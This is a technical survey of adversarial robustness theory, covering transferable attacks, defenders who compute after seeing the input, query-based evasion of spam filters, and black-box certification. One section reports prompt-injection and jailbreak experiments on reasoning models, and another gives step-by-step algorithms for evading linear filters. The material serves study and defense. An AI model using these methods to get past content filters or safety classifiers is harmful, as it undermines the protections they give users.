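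Bubeck, Price, Razenshteyn and Yin Tat Lee then used cryptography to extend this to all efficient learners. Each of their inputs pairs a clear bit of 0 with a pseudorandom string, or a clear bit of 1 with a truly random string. The attacker overwrites the clear bit with 0. The public-key task has much the same design. A defender could notice that the attacker's clear bits are all 0, but if the attacker set each one by a coin toss instead, the altered inputs would also look natural.

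Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan strengthened this in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019). Assuming only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, they constructed tasks where an efficient classifier withstands changes to an eighth of the input bits, but no efficient learner can find it. They also constructed tasks for which robust classifiers exist but none is efficient. In all of these tasks, a single attacker defeats every efficient opponent, as in a Transferable Attack, though the inputs it produces need not look natural.

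Computational hardness can also help the defender. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019), Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody used digital signatures, which polynomial-time attackers cannot forge, to build a learning task. Some classifier for this task withstands all such attackers, but no classifier withstands an attacker with unlimited computing power.

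Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had earlier found limits to this approach in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018). They identified settings in which polynomial-time attackers are as strong as computationally unlimited ones, so limiting the attacker's computation does not help the defender.

### Whether artificial tasks matter

The extension result has some bearing on real tasks, even though real photographs do not come with ciphertexts attached. It shows that high accuracy and easy learning cannot rule out a Transferable Attack, since the extended task is exactly as learnable as the original. Even a perfectly robust classifier for the original photographs would not rule one out. A proof that a real task is safe must therefore also show something else, for instance that inputs have no room for hidden content that changes the correct answer.

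The extension is not evidence that the original task admits a Transferable Attack, because the attacker never alters the photograph and deleting the ciphertext removes the attack. The construction also works on thresholds, which by themselves have a defense against unlimited attackers, so it can turn a task that excludes Transferable Attacks into one that admits them.

The extended task also has an odd ground truth, in which a picture of a cat counts as a dog because of a bit that nobody can read without the secret key. A person labelling the pictures would still call it a cat, and by that standard a classifier that ignores the ciphertext makes no mistake. The construction is more relevant where hidden content does affect the right answer. Gluch and colleagues cite Ball and colleagues (2025), who show that harmful prompts can be indistinguishable from harmless ones to every efficient filter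 that screens prompts before they reach a language model.

Degwekar and colleagues prove that if an efficient robust classifier exists for a task but no efficient learner can find one, the task yields a one-way function and, under further conditions, a weak form of public-key encryption. They would be very surprised if image classification yielded either. They suggest that when a robust classifier exists for a natural task, an efficient way to learn it also exists, but researchers have not yet discovered it.

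However, their theorem counts a task as hard only if one efficient attacker defeats every efficient learner. An image task could lack such an attacker and still be hard to learn robustly if different classifiers were vulnerable to different attacks. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* leaves open whether the advantage cryptography gives the defender extends to natural problems such as image classification.

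## Tasks with many valid answers and defenders who compute after seeing the input

The theorem that every learnable task has a Transferable Attack or an Adversarial Defense covers only classification, where each input has one correct label. Translation and programming tasks have many valid answers. Gluch and colleagues call such tasks generative and construct one that has neither an attack nor a defense. To do so, they prove that a defender who computes after seeing the input can be safe in cases where no published model is safe.

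### Why the proof needs a single correct answer

When a classification task has no Transferable Attack, the proof builds an Adversarial Defense from an ordinary learned classifier f, which the defender publishes, and a random mixture of small defenders. Against every small attacker, the mixture either labels the attacker's inputs correctly or flags them at an unusual rate. The defender then tosses a coin in private. On heads it flags whatever the mixture flags, and on tails it flags every input on which the mixture and f disagree.

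Suppose f and the mixture each mislabel 1% of natural inputs. Then they disagree on at most 2% of them. If an attacker makes f wrong on 40% of inputs while the mixture is wrong on 5%, the two disagree on at least 35%, and the defender can detect the attack from the higher flag rate.

In translation, f and the mixture could both be right about every natural sentence and still never produce the same translation. Checking for disagreement would then flag every natural input as well as every adversarial one, so the defender couldn't use the flag rate to tell them apart. The defender can't check validity directly either, because it has only examples of valid answers and no access to the error oracle.

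### A task in which every answer is a harder question

The counterexample uses a long computation that has to run one step at a time. An input at level ℓ contains the state of the computation after ℓ steps, the number ℓ, and a short proof that the state is correct. A valid answer is a state at least √ℓ steps further on, with its own proof. For an input at level 100, every state with such a proof from level 110 up to a distant upper limit is a valid answer. Each valid answer is also an input at a higher level.

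A natural input has level ℓ with probability 1/2^ℓ, so only about one in a thousand is above level 10. A model can therefore do very well by storing a few certified states. A stored state at level 1,000, for example, is a valid answer to every input up to level 968.

The computation has no substantial shortcut, even with many processors, so a certified state at level one million shows that somebody ran roughly a million steps. Having that state doesn't help anyone skip ahead to much higher levels.

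As in the circle task, half of the natural inputs are unencrypted and half are homomorphically encrypted, which hides their level but still lets a model compute on them.

### Attacking a published model with its own answers

An attacker can attack a published model by starting from a low-level input and repeatedly feeding the model's answers back to it as inputs. Each valid answer raises the level ℓ by at least √ℓ, so m valid answers in a row reach about level m²/4.

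Suppose the defender used 1,000,000 steps for training and the published model uses 100 steps per input. Ignoring constants, about 2,450 valid answers in a row would reach level 1,500,000. Those calls take 245,000 steps, so training and the attack together would use about 1,245,000 steps to reach a level that requires 1,500,000. This is impossible, so the model must give at least one invalid answer.

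The attacker now has an input that the model gets wrong, but its level might be 1,200,000, which any defender would notice. Encrypting the input hides the level. A defender could prepare for this by publishing a model that is better on encrypted inputs than on unencrypted ones. The attacker therefore has to test the model on encrypted inputs and read its answers.

This is why the task uses *identity-based* encryption, in which any string can serve as a public key and a master key generates the matching secret keys. Every encrypted example comes with a secret key for an unrelated identity. The attacker collects these keys, encrypts each test question under an identity whose secret key it holds, decrypts the model's answer and checks the proof. It tries several fresh encryptions at each level and stops when the model fails on all of them.

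The attacker then sends a new encryption of that question half the time and an ordinary unencrypted input the other half, which matches the natural mixture. The model fails on at least about half of the encrypted questions, so it fails on at least about a quarter of everything the attacker sends. The defender's flagging rule can't distinguish these inputs from natural ones without breaking the encryption.

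### Answering from the attacker's own input

Like an ordinary Adversarial Defense, an Active Adversarial Defense publishes a model and a flagging rule, which the attacker can study before choosing inputs. The defender then does further computation on those inputs before giving its final answers, which must meet the same standard for resisting attacks.

In this task, the active defender continues the computation from the state it receives. An input at level 1,000,000 needs only 1,000 more steps. An attacker who wants a harder input has to do most of the computation. Reaching level 4,000,000 takes the attacker 4,000,000 steps, and the defender can answer with 2,000 more. If the input is encrypted, the defender runs the same steps under the encryption.

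The budgets in the running-time theorem omit factors that depend only on the security parameter. Let S be the training budget and let E, much smaller than √S, be the most computation the published model may use per input.

- An Active Adversarial Defense exists that trains with budget S, spends about √S on each input and resists attackers with budgets up to any fixed multiple of S.
- No Adversarial Defense with budget S exists, even against attackers with a budget of only about √S × E.

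The exact exponent is 1/(2η), slightly worse than the 1/2 of a square root. Here η lies between 1/2 and 1, and is closer to 1 when parallel hardware helps less. With S = 10¹² and η = 0.9, the active defender needs about 4.6 million steps per input, instead of the 1 million that a square root would give.

This result depends on the limit E. Gluch and colleagues acknowledge that a published model allowed √S steps per input could run the active defender's procedure and be just as safe. The active defender wins here because it can use more steps per input, and the timing matters only because the rules allow more steps in the later phase.

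### The version with samples

A companion theorem is about the number of training examples instead of the number of steps. Each clear example contains a fresh digital signature that nobody can forge, so the only way to get more signatures is to draw more examples. An input at level ℓ carries a short proof that its maker knows ℓ different signatures, without revealing them. A valid answer must prove knowledge of at least ℓ + √ℓ signatures.

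Suppose the defender trains on K = 10,000 examples and the attacker may draw K/4, or 2,500. The defender keeps 2,500 signatures private and publishes a model containing proofs up to level 2,500. The attacker can't produce a valid input above that level, and answering an input at level 2,500 takes 2,550 signatures. The active defender draws 400 new examples, takes 50 new signatures from them and builds the proof. In general, the active defender needs a number of new examples proportional to √K. No Adversarial Defense trained on K examples can resist even attackers who draw only √K examples, up to logarithmic factors.

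Giving the published model more computation per input doesn't help in this version, because no feasible amount of computation can forge a signature. The active defender doesn't need new examples. About 5,000 of its 10,000 training examples are unencrypted, so it could have kept 2,550 signatures from the start and answered without drawing more. Its advantage over a published model comes from withholding signatures until the attacker has committed to an input.

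### Neither an attack nor a defense

In the running-time version, the active defender uses nothing from training when it answers, so its answering procedure is a complete defender by itself, with a budget of about √S. This defender correctly answers whatever an attacker with budget S sends, so no such attacker can fool every defender with a budget that small. The task therefore has no Transferable Attack, and the running-time theorem already rules out an Adversarial Defense.

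This doesn't contradict the theorem for classification, which gives the stronger party a full quadratic advantage. In the counterexample the advantage is slightly less than quadratic. Gluch and colleagues leave two questions open:

- Does every learnable generative task admit a Transferable Attack or an Adversarial Defense when the stronger party has a quadratic advantage, or at least some polynomial one?
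- Is there a classification task that admits neither when the advantage is less than quadratic?

The same construction can't settle the question about classification. Because each input has only one correct label, a defender can publish an ordinary classifier and run the active procedure inside its private flagging rule, which flags any input on which the two disagree. This turns any active defense into an ordinary one with about the same total budget.

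The proofs assume that several cryptographic tools exist.

| Tool | Role in the task | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Non-parallelizing languages | Provide a computation that parallel hardware cannot speed up much | Running time |
| Incrementally verifiable computation | Gives each state a short proof that anyone can extend by one step | Running time |
| Strongly unforgeable signatures | Make examples the only source of signatures | Samples |
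| Zero-knowledge succinct arguments (zk-SNARKs) | Prove knowledge of many signatures without revealing them | Samples |
| Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption | Hides levels, allows computation on hidden inputs and lets the attacker test the model | Both |

These assumptions go well beyond the public-key encryption used in the simplest Transferable Attacks. For instance, the homomorphic encryption must have an overhead per operation that doesn't grow with the length of the computation. Gluch and colleagues say they wanted to demonstrate the limitation, not to minimize the assumptions.

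### What longer reasoning does for real models

Experiments had already suggested that models are harder to fool when they compute for longer before answering, and Gluch and colleagues present their theorem as formal evidence for this. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI models that reason in text before they answer. In one set of tests, the prompt contained a math problem and a passage that the model was told to ignore. The attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model give a particular answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. When the attacker filled the passage with examples of the wrong behavior, adding more examples raised the success rate, but for any fixed number of examples, the rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. The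 models had no adversarial training for these tasks.

Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort, without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. Successful prompts also transferred less well to higher levels. Of 80 prompts that had worked at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest and 19% at the highest.

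Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in 12 open models by controlling the length of their reasoning. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens (word fragments), the model QwQ-32B went from correctly ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to about 75%.

### Where the gains vanish

Longer reasoning did little against requests for harmful information. Zaremba and colleagues found that an automated attacker that rephrased such requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort. They blame unclear rules, because answering a rephrased request that no longer shows harmful intent may not break the model's policy. Wu and colleagues likewise found that the model Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests regardless of its reasoning limit.

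The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues looked for failures in the reasoning itself, as an attacker could if the reasoning were visible. By this measure, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B to planted instructions fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. They explain the drop by calculating how risk grows with length. If each token has a probability of at least p of containing something harmful, the chance that L tokens contain something harmful is at least 1 − (1 − p)^L. With p = 0.01%, this lower bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The attacks were the same as before, so the drop reflects a stricter definition of failure, not attackers who learned from the reasoning. How much it matters depends on the attacker's goal, since a secret key that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, but a planted instruction may do no harm if it doesn't affect the final answer.

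Attackers can also target the reasoning process. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool, though the prompt worked less well on o1-preview. At all but the lowest effort level, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. This may be partly because difficult prompts cause both long reasoning and mistakes.

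The gains were small on adversarial images. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts images. The test pictures were crafted to fool Google's Bard, so this was a transfer attack. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the model's error rate on these pictures fell only from 46% to 39% and then leveled off.

McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation helps more when the model's training already covers the components of the attacked input. They tested three related vision-language models, which had received different amounts of adversarial training, on pictures that contained a written insult. The attacker changed the pixels slightly to make the model repeat the insult. In half of the tests, the prompt told the model to ignore any text in the picture. The table gives the attacker's loss after 300 optimization steps, and a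 higher loss means the attacker is further from success.

| Model | Adversarial training | Loss without the instruction | Loss with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Moderate | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction clearly helped only the model with the most adversarial training. Each figure averages just two runs, and adding an instruction is not the same as lengthening the reasoning. A more direct test used a reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B. On the Bard pictures, longer reasoning helped this model little before McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained the part that processes images, but helped significantly afterward.

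### Why the formal defender is not a model that reasons longer

The active defender in the running-time theorem never consults the published model. It runs a known algorithm from a state that comes with a proof of correctness, so it will almost certainly give a correct answer to any valid input that an attacker within the budget can produce. A reasoning model, by contrast, generates every step with the same network that the attacker is trying to fool, and if it misreads a picture at the start, all of its later reasoning may build on the mistake. The image experiments suggest that a reasoning model's gains depend heavily on its training, whereas the formal defender needs no training.

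The theorem therefore shows that computation after the input arrives *can* provide robustness that a published model using less computation cannot, but it doesn't explain the gains in o1 or predict when they will occur. Results from image classifiers give reason for caution. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation in which Croce and colleagues tested defenses that do extra work on each input. Against attacks designed for the defense, none of them improved on fixed models, and all of them increased the computation needed for inference. It is still open whether any task requires a robust defender to reuse its trained model when it answers, as a reasoning model does.

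## How many queries it takes to evade one fixed classifier

An attacker who can submit inputs to a classifier and see its answers can search for a mistake directly instead of relying on transfer. Theorists studied such attacks on spam filters years before anyone reported adversarial examples in deep networks. In their work, the classifier stays fixed during the attack, and every query is hard-label, meaning it returns only "flagged" or "passed".

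### The cheapest way past a filter

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) consider a spammer whose ideal message doesn't get past a filter. Every change makes the message less effective, so each feature has a weight per unit of change, and the cost of an altered message is the weighted sum of its changes. For example, removing the product's name has a higher cost than removing an ordinary word. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that the filter passes.

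The attacker wants a message that passes and costs at most 1 + ε times this minimum, where ε is a tolerance, not a perturbation budget. If the minimum is 20 and ε is 0.1, any passing message that costs up to 22 will do. The attacker starts with one flagged message and one that passes, and may query any combination of feature values.

Against some filters, a spammer can do no better than try messages one by one. Suppose a filter passes only two messages, one that the spammer already has and one that the spammer would much rather send. Every other query returns "flagged" and rules out only the message tried. Any useful guarantee about the number of queries therefore requires an assumption about the family of classifiers.

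### Finding the weights of a linear filter

A linear filter flags a message when a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. If features can take any real value, Lowd and Meek's algorithm works as follows.

1. Start from the flagged message and change its features one at a time to match the passing message. At some point the answer flips, so the feature changed last has a non-zero weight. With n features, this takes at most n queries.
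2. Treat that feature's weight as 1. Use binary search on the feature to find a point almost exactly on the boundary, then move one unit away from the boundary.
3. For every other feature, search for the change that crosses the boundary from there. A feature that has to move by 0.25 has weight 4, and one that has to move by 2 has weight 0.5.
4. Pick the feature with the highest ratio of weight to price, and change it alone in the ideal message until the filter passes the message.

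Changing one feature is enough because both the score and the cost are sums over features. Suppose the score must fall by 6, and three features have weights of 4, 3 and 1 and costs per unit of change of 2, 1 and 1. Changing only the first feature costs 3, only the second costs 2, and only the third costs 6. Any mixture of changes costs more than 2.

### When the features are words

Many spam filters check only whether a word is present. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given word can ever affect such a filter's answer is NP-complete. If all word changes count equally, a simple search can still find a message that passes the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The search starts from a message that passes and lists how it differs from the one the attacker wants to send. It drops any change the message can pass without, replaces two changes with one whenever the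 result still passes, and stops when neither step works. If a list less than half as long existed, its most helpful change would do more than the two least helpful changes in the final list combined, so the search would not have stopped.

Lowd and Meek tested an optimized version on two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, which they trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker could only add or remove words from a fixed list.

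| Words available | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 at random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 at random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 |

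The median attack changed at most 17% more words than the minimum, and the worst changed 50% more. With a shorter word list, the attacker needed many fewer queries and had to change only a few more words. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a first word that mattered (16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy).

### Classifiers with one convex class

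*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends the problem to every two-class classifier in which at least one class is a convex set. This family includes linear classifiers, anomaly detectors that flag everything outside a sphere, and the restricted ReLU networks that Charles and colleagues studied.

The attacker narrows down the minimal cost by binary search. At the start they know an upper limit, which is the cost of their passing example, and a lower limit, below which the classifier flags everything. Let G be the upper limit divided by the lower one. Each step tests the geometric mean of the two limits, which replaces G with its square root. The search ends when G is at most 1 + ε, after

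L = ⌈log₂(log₂ G / log₂(1 + ε))⌉

steps. With G = 1,024 and ε = 0.01, log₂ G is 10 and log₂ 1.01 is about 0.0144. The quotient is about 697, whose logarithm is 9.4, so L = 10. The ratio falls from 1,024 to 32, then to 5.7, and reaches 1.007 after the tenth step. If G had started at a million, the search would have needed only one more step.

To test a cost C, the attacker must find out whether any input of cost C or less passes. In D dimensions, this takes at most 2D queries if the flagged class is convex and the cost is a weighted sum of the changes, as in Lowd and Meek's model. The inputs that cost at most C then form a diamond with 2D corners, each of which changes a single feature. If the classifier flags every corner, convexity means that it flags everything in the diamond, so C becomes the new lower limit. If a corner passes, the attacker has an evading input of cost C, so C becomes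 the new upper limit.

Nelson and colleagues call this procedure a multi-line search. It takes at most 2D × L queries, or 15,680 for 784 features and L = 10. When a corner passes, the attacker can also drop every direction in which the classifier flagged the point at the same cost, because the classifier must also flag every lower-cost point in that direction.

A refined version takes K steps along one direction before it checks the others. With K close to √L, it needs at most

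L + (⌈L/K⌉ + K + 1) × 2D

queries, which grows like L + √L × D. For 784 features and L = 10, this is 12,554, a modest saving. Because L grows so slowly, the saving rarely gets much larger. Even if G is a million and ε is one in a million, L is only 24, and the bound falls from 37,632 to 17,272.

No method can guarantee success with fewer queries than the larger of D and L. The binary search requires L queries. At least D are needed because, with D queries or fewer, all the flagged inputs the attacker has seen lie in one flat slice of the space, so the attacker can't tell how far the flagged class extends beyond that slice.

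If only the passing class is convex, a passing input close to the attacker's ideal input need not lie at a corner. Nelson and colleagues use a random walk to sample inputs from the passing class. If none is close enough, the attacker cuts the class roughly in half with a plane, keeps the half that contains every closer input, and samples again. The number of queries grows like D⁵, ignoring logarithmic factors. For D = 784 features, D⁵ is about 3 × 10¹⁴, so the search is hardly practical even though its query count is polynomial.

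### Where the cost becomes exponential

The corner test depends on how the attacker measures cost. Under the ℓ2 norm, the inputs within a given cost form a ball, which has no corners. If the flagged class is convex, the attacker can be sure that the classifier flags a whole ball only after seeing it flag enough points to enclose that ball. In high dimensions this takes an enormous number of points. Nelson and colleagues prove that getting within a factor 1 + ε of the minimal cost can require at least

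((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((D − 2)/2)

queries. The table gives this bound for 784 features.

| Cost relative to the minimum | Queries needed in the worst case, at least |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 7 × 10⁴⁸ |
| 3 times | 10²⁰ |
| 5 times | 8.5 million |
| 10 times | 51 |

The search over single features still works under the ℓ2 norm, but it guarantees only a factor of √D, which is 28 for 784 features. For a factor of 10, the formula gives a weaker bound than the general minimum of D queries, so it is of little use for assessing attackers who would accept a perturbation that large. The max norm has a similar problem, since getting within a factor of 1.5 can take at least 2⁶⁴ queries with 784 features.

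These are worst cases, in which the flagged class is nearly a perfect ball around the attacker's ideal input. They do not apply to linear classifiers, because an attacker who has estimated the weights can calculate the evasion closest to that input under any of these norms. They also do not predict how many queries a modern hard-label attack needs against an image network, whose classes are unlikely to be convex. A bound for a classifier trained on secret data must depend on how unpredictable its boundary is, rather than on the worst possible boundary.

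### Evading a classifier without reconstructing it

Nelson and colleagues show that evading a classifier can take far fewer queries than reconstructing its boundary. They cite a 2009 result by Rademacher and Goyal that the number of queries needed to learn a general convex set is exponential in D. With a weighted-sum cost, evading the same kind of classifier takes at most 2D × L queries.

For example, suppose the attacker's ideal input is at (0, 0) in the plane and the flagged class is convex. The classifier flags the four points at distance 1 along the axes and passes (1.01, 0). The minimal cost is then between 1 and 1.01, so (1.01, 0) is within 1% of the best possible evasion. But the attacker still knows almost nothing about the rest of the boundary. The flagged class might end just above (0, 1) or extend to (0, 1000).

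Many classifiers are usually still consistent with the answers an attacker has received. Reconstructing the boundary requires more queries until these candidates agree almost everywhere, but evading the classifier only requires finding one input that evades all the remaining candidates with a small change.

How many queries an attacker saves by evading a classifier instead of copying it depends on the family of classifiers and on the norm used to measure the attacker's changes. A linear classifier has so few parameters that finding its weights takes little more effort than evading it. Under the ℓ2 norm, evasion can take exponentially many queries. Still, a company cannot assume that a model is hard to evade because it is hard to copy.

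These theorems assume that the attacker knows which features the filter uses, receives answers without noise and can query any point in feature space. A real spammer may lack these advantages. Nelson and colleagues point out that a real query must be an actual email, and that it is generally difficult to write an email with a chosen set of feature values.

### Measuring robustness through queries

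A customer who can only query a classifier may want to know how often an attacker could fool it. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) calls this problem black-box certification. The customer must use a sample of labelled natural inputs to estimate the share of natural inputs for which the classifier gives a different label somewhere within the perturbation budget. The number of queries may depend on the desired accuracy and confidence, but not on the particular classifier.

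Suppose the classifier is a straight line in the plane, and the attacker can change the two coordinates by a total of at most 1, so the reachable points again form a diamond around the input. If the line separates any part of the diamond from its center, it also separates at least one corner from the center. Five queries per input, one at the center and four at the corners, therefore show whether an attacker could fool the classifier there. By a standard sampling bound, 738 inputs are enough to estimate the share of inputs where an attacker could succeed to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. This takes 3,690 queries in total.

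Ashtiani and colleagues call such a set of points a witness set. The labels of its points reveal whether an input has an adversarial example, for every classifier in the hypothesis class. To see when a finite witness set exists, consider the parts of the allowed region that some classifier in the class can separate from the rest. If there are finitely many smallest parts, and every other part contains one of them, then one point from each smallest part is enough. (The theorem leaves out the condition that every other part must contain a smallest one, but the proof relies on it.)

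A diamond's smallest parts are its corners, but a circle has infinitely many because a line can touch any single point on its edge. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that under an ℓ2 budget, no fixed number of queries is enough, even when the classifier's boundary is a straight line in the plane. Whatever points the certifier has queried, one line that just cuts the circle and another that just misses it both fit the answers. The proof covers only deterministic certifiers.

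Allowing a small tolerance solves this problem. The customer accepts any estimate between the share for a budget of 1 and the share for a budget of 1 + γ. A regular polygon that fits between the two circles serves as the witness set. It needs 23 corners when γ = 1% and 8 when γ = 10%. These numbers are small in the plane, but the number of corners needed to fit a shape between two such spheres grows exponentially with the dimension. The exponential bound of Nelson and colleagues has the same cause.

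Even tolerant certification fails for some very simple classes. In one example, each classifier labels a single point p positive and everything else negative. The class has VC dimension 1, so it is easy to learn in the ordinary sense. But to find out whether p lies within the budget of an input, the customer has to query p exactly, and no finite number of queries guarantees that. If p does lie within the budget, it is an adversarial example and counts against the classifier's robustness, but an attacker who relies on queries would almost certainly never find it.

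### What an efficient attacker implies for a learner

This example suggests judging a classifier by the adversarial examples that an attacker can find. Ashtiani and colleagues show that if a small number of queries is always enough to find them, the defender benefits as well. Their theorem assumes a very capable attacker:

- It finds an adversarial example for every input that has one.
- It queries only points within the budget of the inputs it attacks.
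- It needs only a constant number of queries per input.

The theorem also assumes that some classifier in the hypothesis class is perfectly accurate and robust, and that the class has a proper compression scheme. Such a scheme can pick a few labelled examples from a large set and use them to construct a classifier in the class that labels the whole set correctly. Let d be the VC dimension, α the allowed rate of errors under attack, and t = d/α². A learner then needs on the order of t × log² t examples to find a robust classifier.

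The learner simulates the attacker on every training input. The perfect classifier gives the same label throughout each input's budget, so the learner knows the correct answer to every query the attacker would make. It adds these queries to the training set and finds a classifier that labels all of them correctly. The attacker would receive the same answers from this new classifier and again find nothing. Because the attacker never misses an adversarial example, the new classifier has none at the training inputs. The compression scheme then extends this result to new inputs. For lines in the plane with the diamond-shaped budget, the learner only has to add the four corners around each training point.

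The best general method known before this theorem could need a number of examples exponential in d. Ashtiani and colleagues also conclude that if robust learning needs many examples, adversarial examples must be hard to find. This is true only in the narrow sense that the theorem would then rule out an attacker who finds *every* adversarial example with a constant number of queries per input. An attacker who finds 90% of them could still exist, and their paper leaves such imperfect attackers as an open question.

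### Learning from counterexamples

A successful attack gives the defender a misclassified input to train on. Głuch and Urbanke (2021), in *Exponential Separation between Two Learning Models and Adversarial Robustness*, ask how much faster a learner improves with such inputs than with random ones. Their learner shows its current classifier to a teacher, who returns a random natural input that the classifier gets wrong, along with the correct label.

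Learning a threshold on a line shows the advantage of counterexamples over random examples. Suppose the true threshold is 0.50, and the learner sets its own at the lowest positive example it has seen, currently 0.52. Each counterexample falls at random between 0.50 and the learner's threshold, so on average it halves the error. Ten counterexamples reduce the error from 2% to about 0.002%. A learner with random examples would need about 50,000 to reach the same error, because almost all of them fall where the classifier is already right.

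For any hypothesis class of VC dimension d, Głuch and Urbanke prove that a learner can reach error α, with probability at least 1 − δ, using on the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) × log⁹(1/α)

counterexamples. With random examples, the number can grow in proportion to 1/α, so the gap is exponential.

The learner in the proof builds a sequence of classifiers and combines their votes. In each round, it asks for counterexamples to the current vote and fits a new classifier to them. This alone could fail, because a classifier trained only on past mistakes may be wrong where the vote was right. The learner therefore also shows the teacher altered versions of the vote, in which it reverses every answer given with a certain margin. Counterexamples to these versions include inputs that the real vote gets right. The learner also caps the margin so that later classifiers can still correct the vote's wrong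 answers.

The ninth power makes the bound useless at ordinary error rates. With α = 1%, log⁹(1/α) is about 25 million, while 1/α is 100. If we ignore constants, the bound for counterexamples is the smaller of the two only when α is below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Głuch and Urbanke believe the true number is closer to d × log(1/α), which would make a difference at realistic error rates, but they have not proved it.

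### Attacks as teachers

Głuch and Urbanke see their theorem as support for an experimental finding. In 2019, Stutz, Hein and Schiele trained networks on adversarial examples that a generator kept close to natural images. These networks made fewer errors on ordinary test images than normally trained networks given the same number of samples. Głuch and Urbanke repeated part of the experiment on Fashion-MNIST and found the same advantage at most training-set sizes. The success rate of attacks limited to natural-looking images also fell faster as the training set grew.

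The teacher in the theorem returns mistakes in proportion to how often they occur in nature, while the attack in the experiment returns whichever mistake it finds first from a given starting image. Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge this difference and assume that it is small, but it may be large for ordinary adversarial examples, because many of them are unlike any natural image. Using those examples trains the network to label inputs it would otherwise never receive, which may not improve its accuracy on natural images.

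They also suggest using the result as a defense. If an attacker always behaved like the teacher, the learner would probably reach a very low error within a small number of rounds. So with probability at least 2/3, either the learner reaches that error or the attacker departs from the teacher's behavior on at least one classifier it sees. If the attacker knows too little to teach the learner that well, it will likely depart from the teacher's behavior.

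This gives little protection, because an attacker can succeed without behaving like the teacher. An attacker who sends the same misclassified input every time fools the classifier on every attempt, although the teacher would have returned a variety of mistakes. Głuch and Urbanke do not claim that their result gives real systems a provable defense.

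## How many queries it takes when the training data are secret

A worst-case bound covers the hardest boundary to attack in a family, but an attacker who knows the training method can often guess roughly where the boundary lies. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, by Głuch and Urbanke, accounts for this by assuming that the attacker knows the distribution of natural inputs, the ground truth and the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. The defender keeps secret only the training examples and any random numbers the algorithm uses. An attacker who also knew these could run the algorithm and get an exact copy of the classifier without any queries.

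### Half of the possible damage

The definition describes an attack in three steps.

1. The learner draws m training examples and trains a classifier f.
2. The attacker makes up to q hard-label queries and may choose each one after seeing the earlier answers.
3. The attacker commits to a perturbation function p, which specifies where to move every possible input, by at most ε each.

The damage is the share of natural inputs that p moves into the error set of f. With full knowledge of f, the attacker could make the damage equal to the adversarial risk. The attack succeeds if the damage is at least half the adversarial risk. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries q with which some attacker succeeds for at least 99% of training sets. In a more general version, the attacker must reach a share α of the maximum damage and may fail with probability κ.

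The attacker makes no queries after the second step. Głuch and Urbanke modelled the definition on the surrogate attack of Papernot and colleagues, which has the same restriction. Unlike the perfect attacker of Ashtiani and colleagues, this attacker may miss some adversarial examples.

In the threshold example, the number of queries needed depends on the required share of damage. The true threshold is 0.50, ε is 0.05, and the learner returns a threshold close to 0.50. The attacker moves half of the inputs between 0.45 and 0.55 to just above 0.50, the other half to just below it, and all other inputs 0.05 toward 0.50. If the learned threshold is 0.52, this moves 7% of inputs into the error set, which is more than half of the 12% adversarial risk. The same attack works equally well if the learned threshold is 0.48, so the query complexity of doing half the damage is zero. To do the full damage,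 the attacker needs one query, at 0.50, to find out which side the learned threshold is on.

### Why q answers allow at most 2^q attacks

The main theorem uses a counting argument. The attacker's first query is fixed in advance, the second depends on one yes-or-no answer, the third on two answers, and so on. After q queries there are at most 2^q possible sequences of answers, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different perturbation functions.

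Let s be the success probability of the best single perturbation function, meaning the share of training sets for which it does at least half of the maximum damage. Each of the attacker's functions succeeds on at most a share s of training sets, so together they succeed on at most 2^q × s. The attacker must succeed on at least 1 − κ, which gives

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s)

For example, if no perturbation works for more than one training set in a million, an attacker who is allowed to fail 1% of the time needs at least 20 queries. The same argument works whatever share of the damage the attacker must achieve. Making random choices doesn't help the attacker, because at least one fixed set of those choices does as well as the average.

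The argument depends on each query having only two possible answers. A classifier with 1,000 classes can give 1,000 different answers, which reduces the bound by a factor of about ten. A classifier that returns scores can reveal even more per query.

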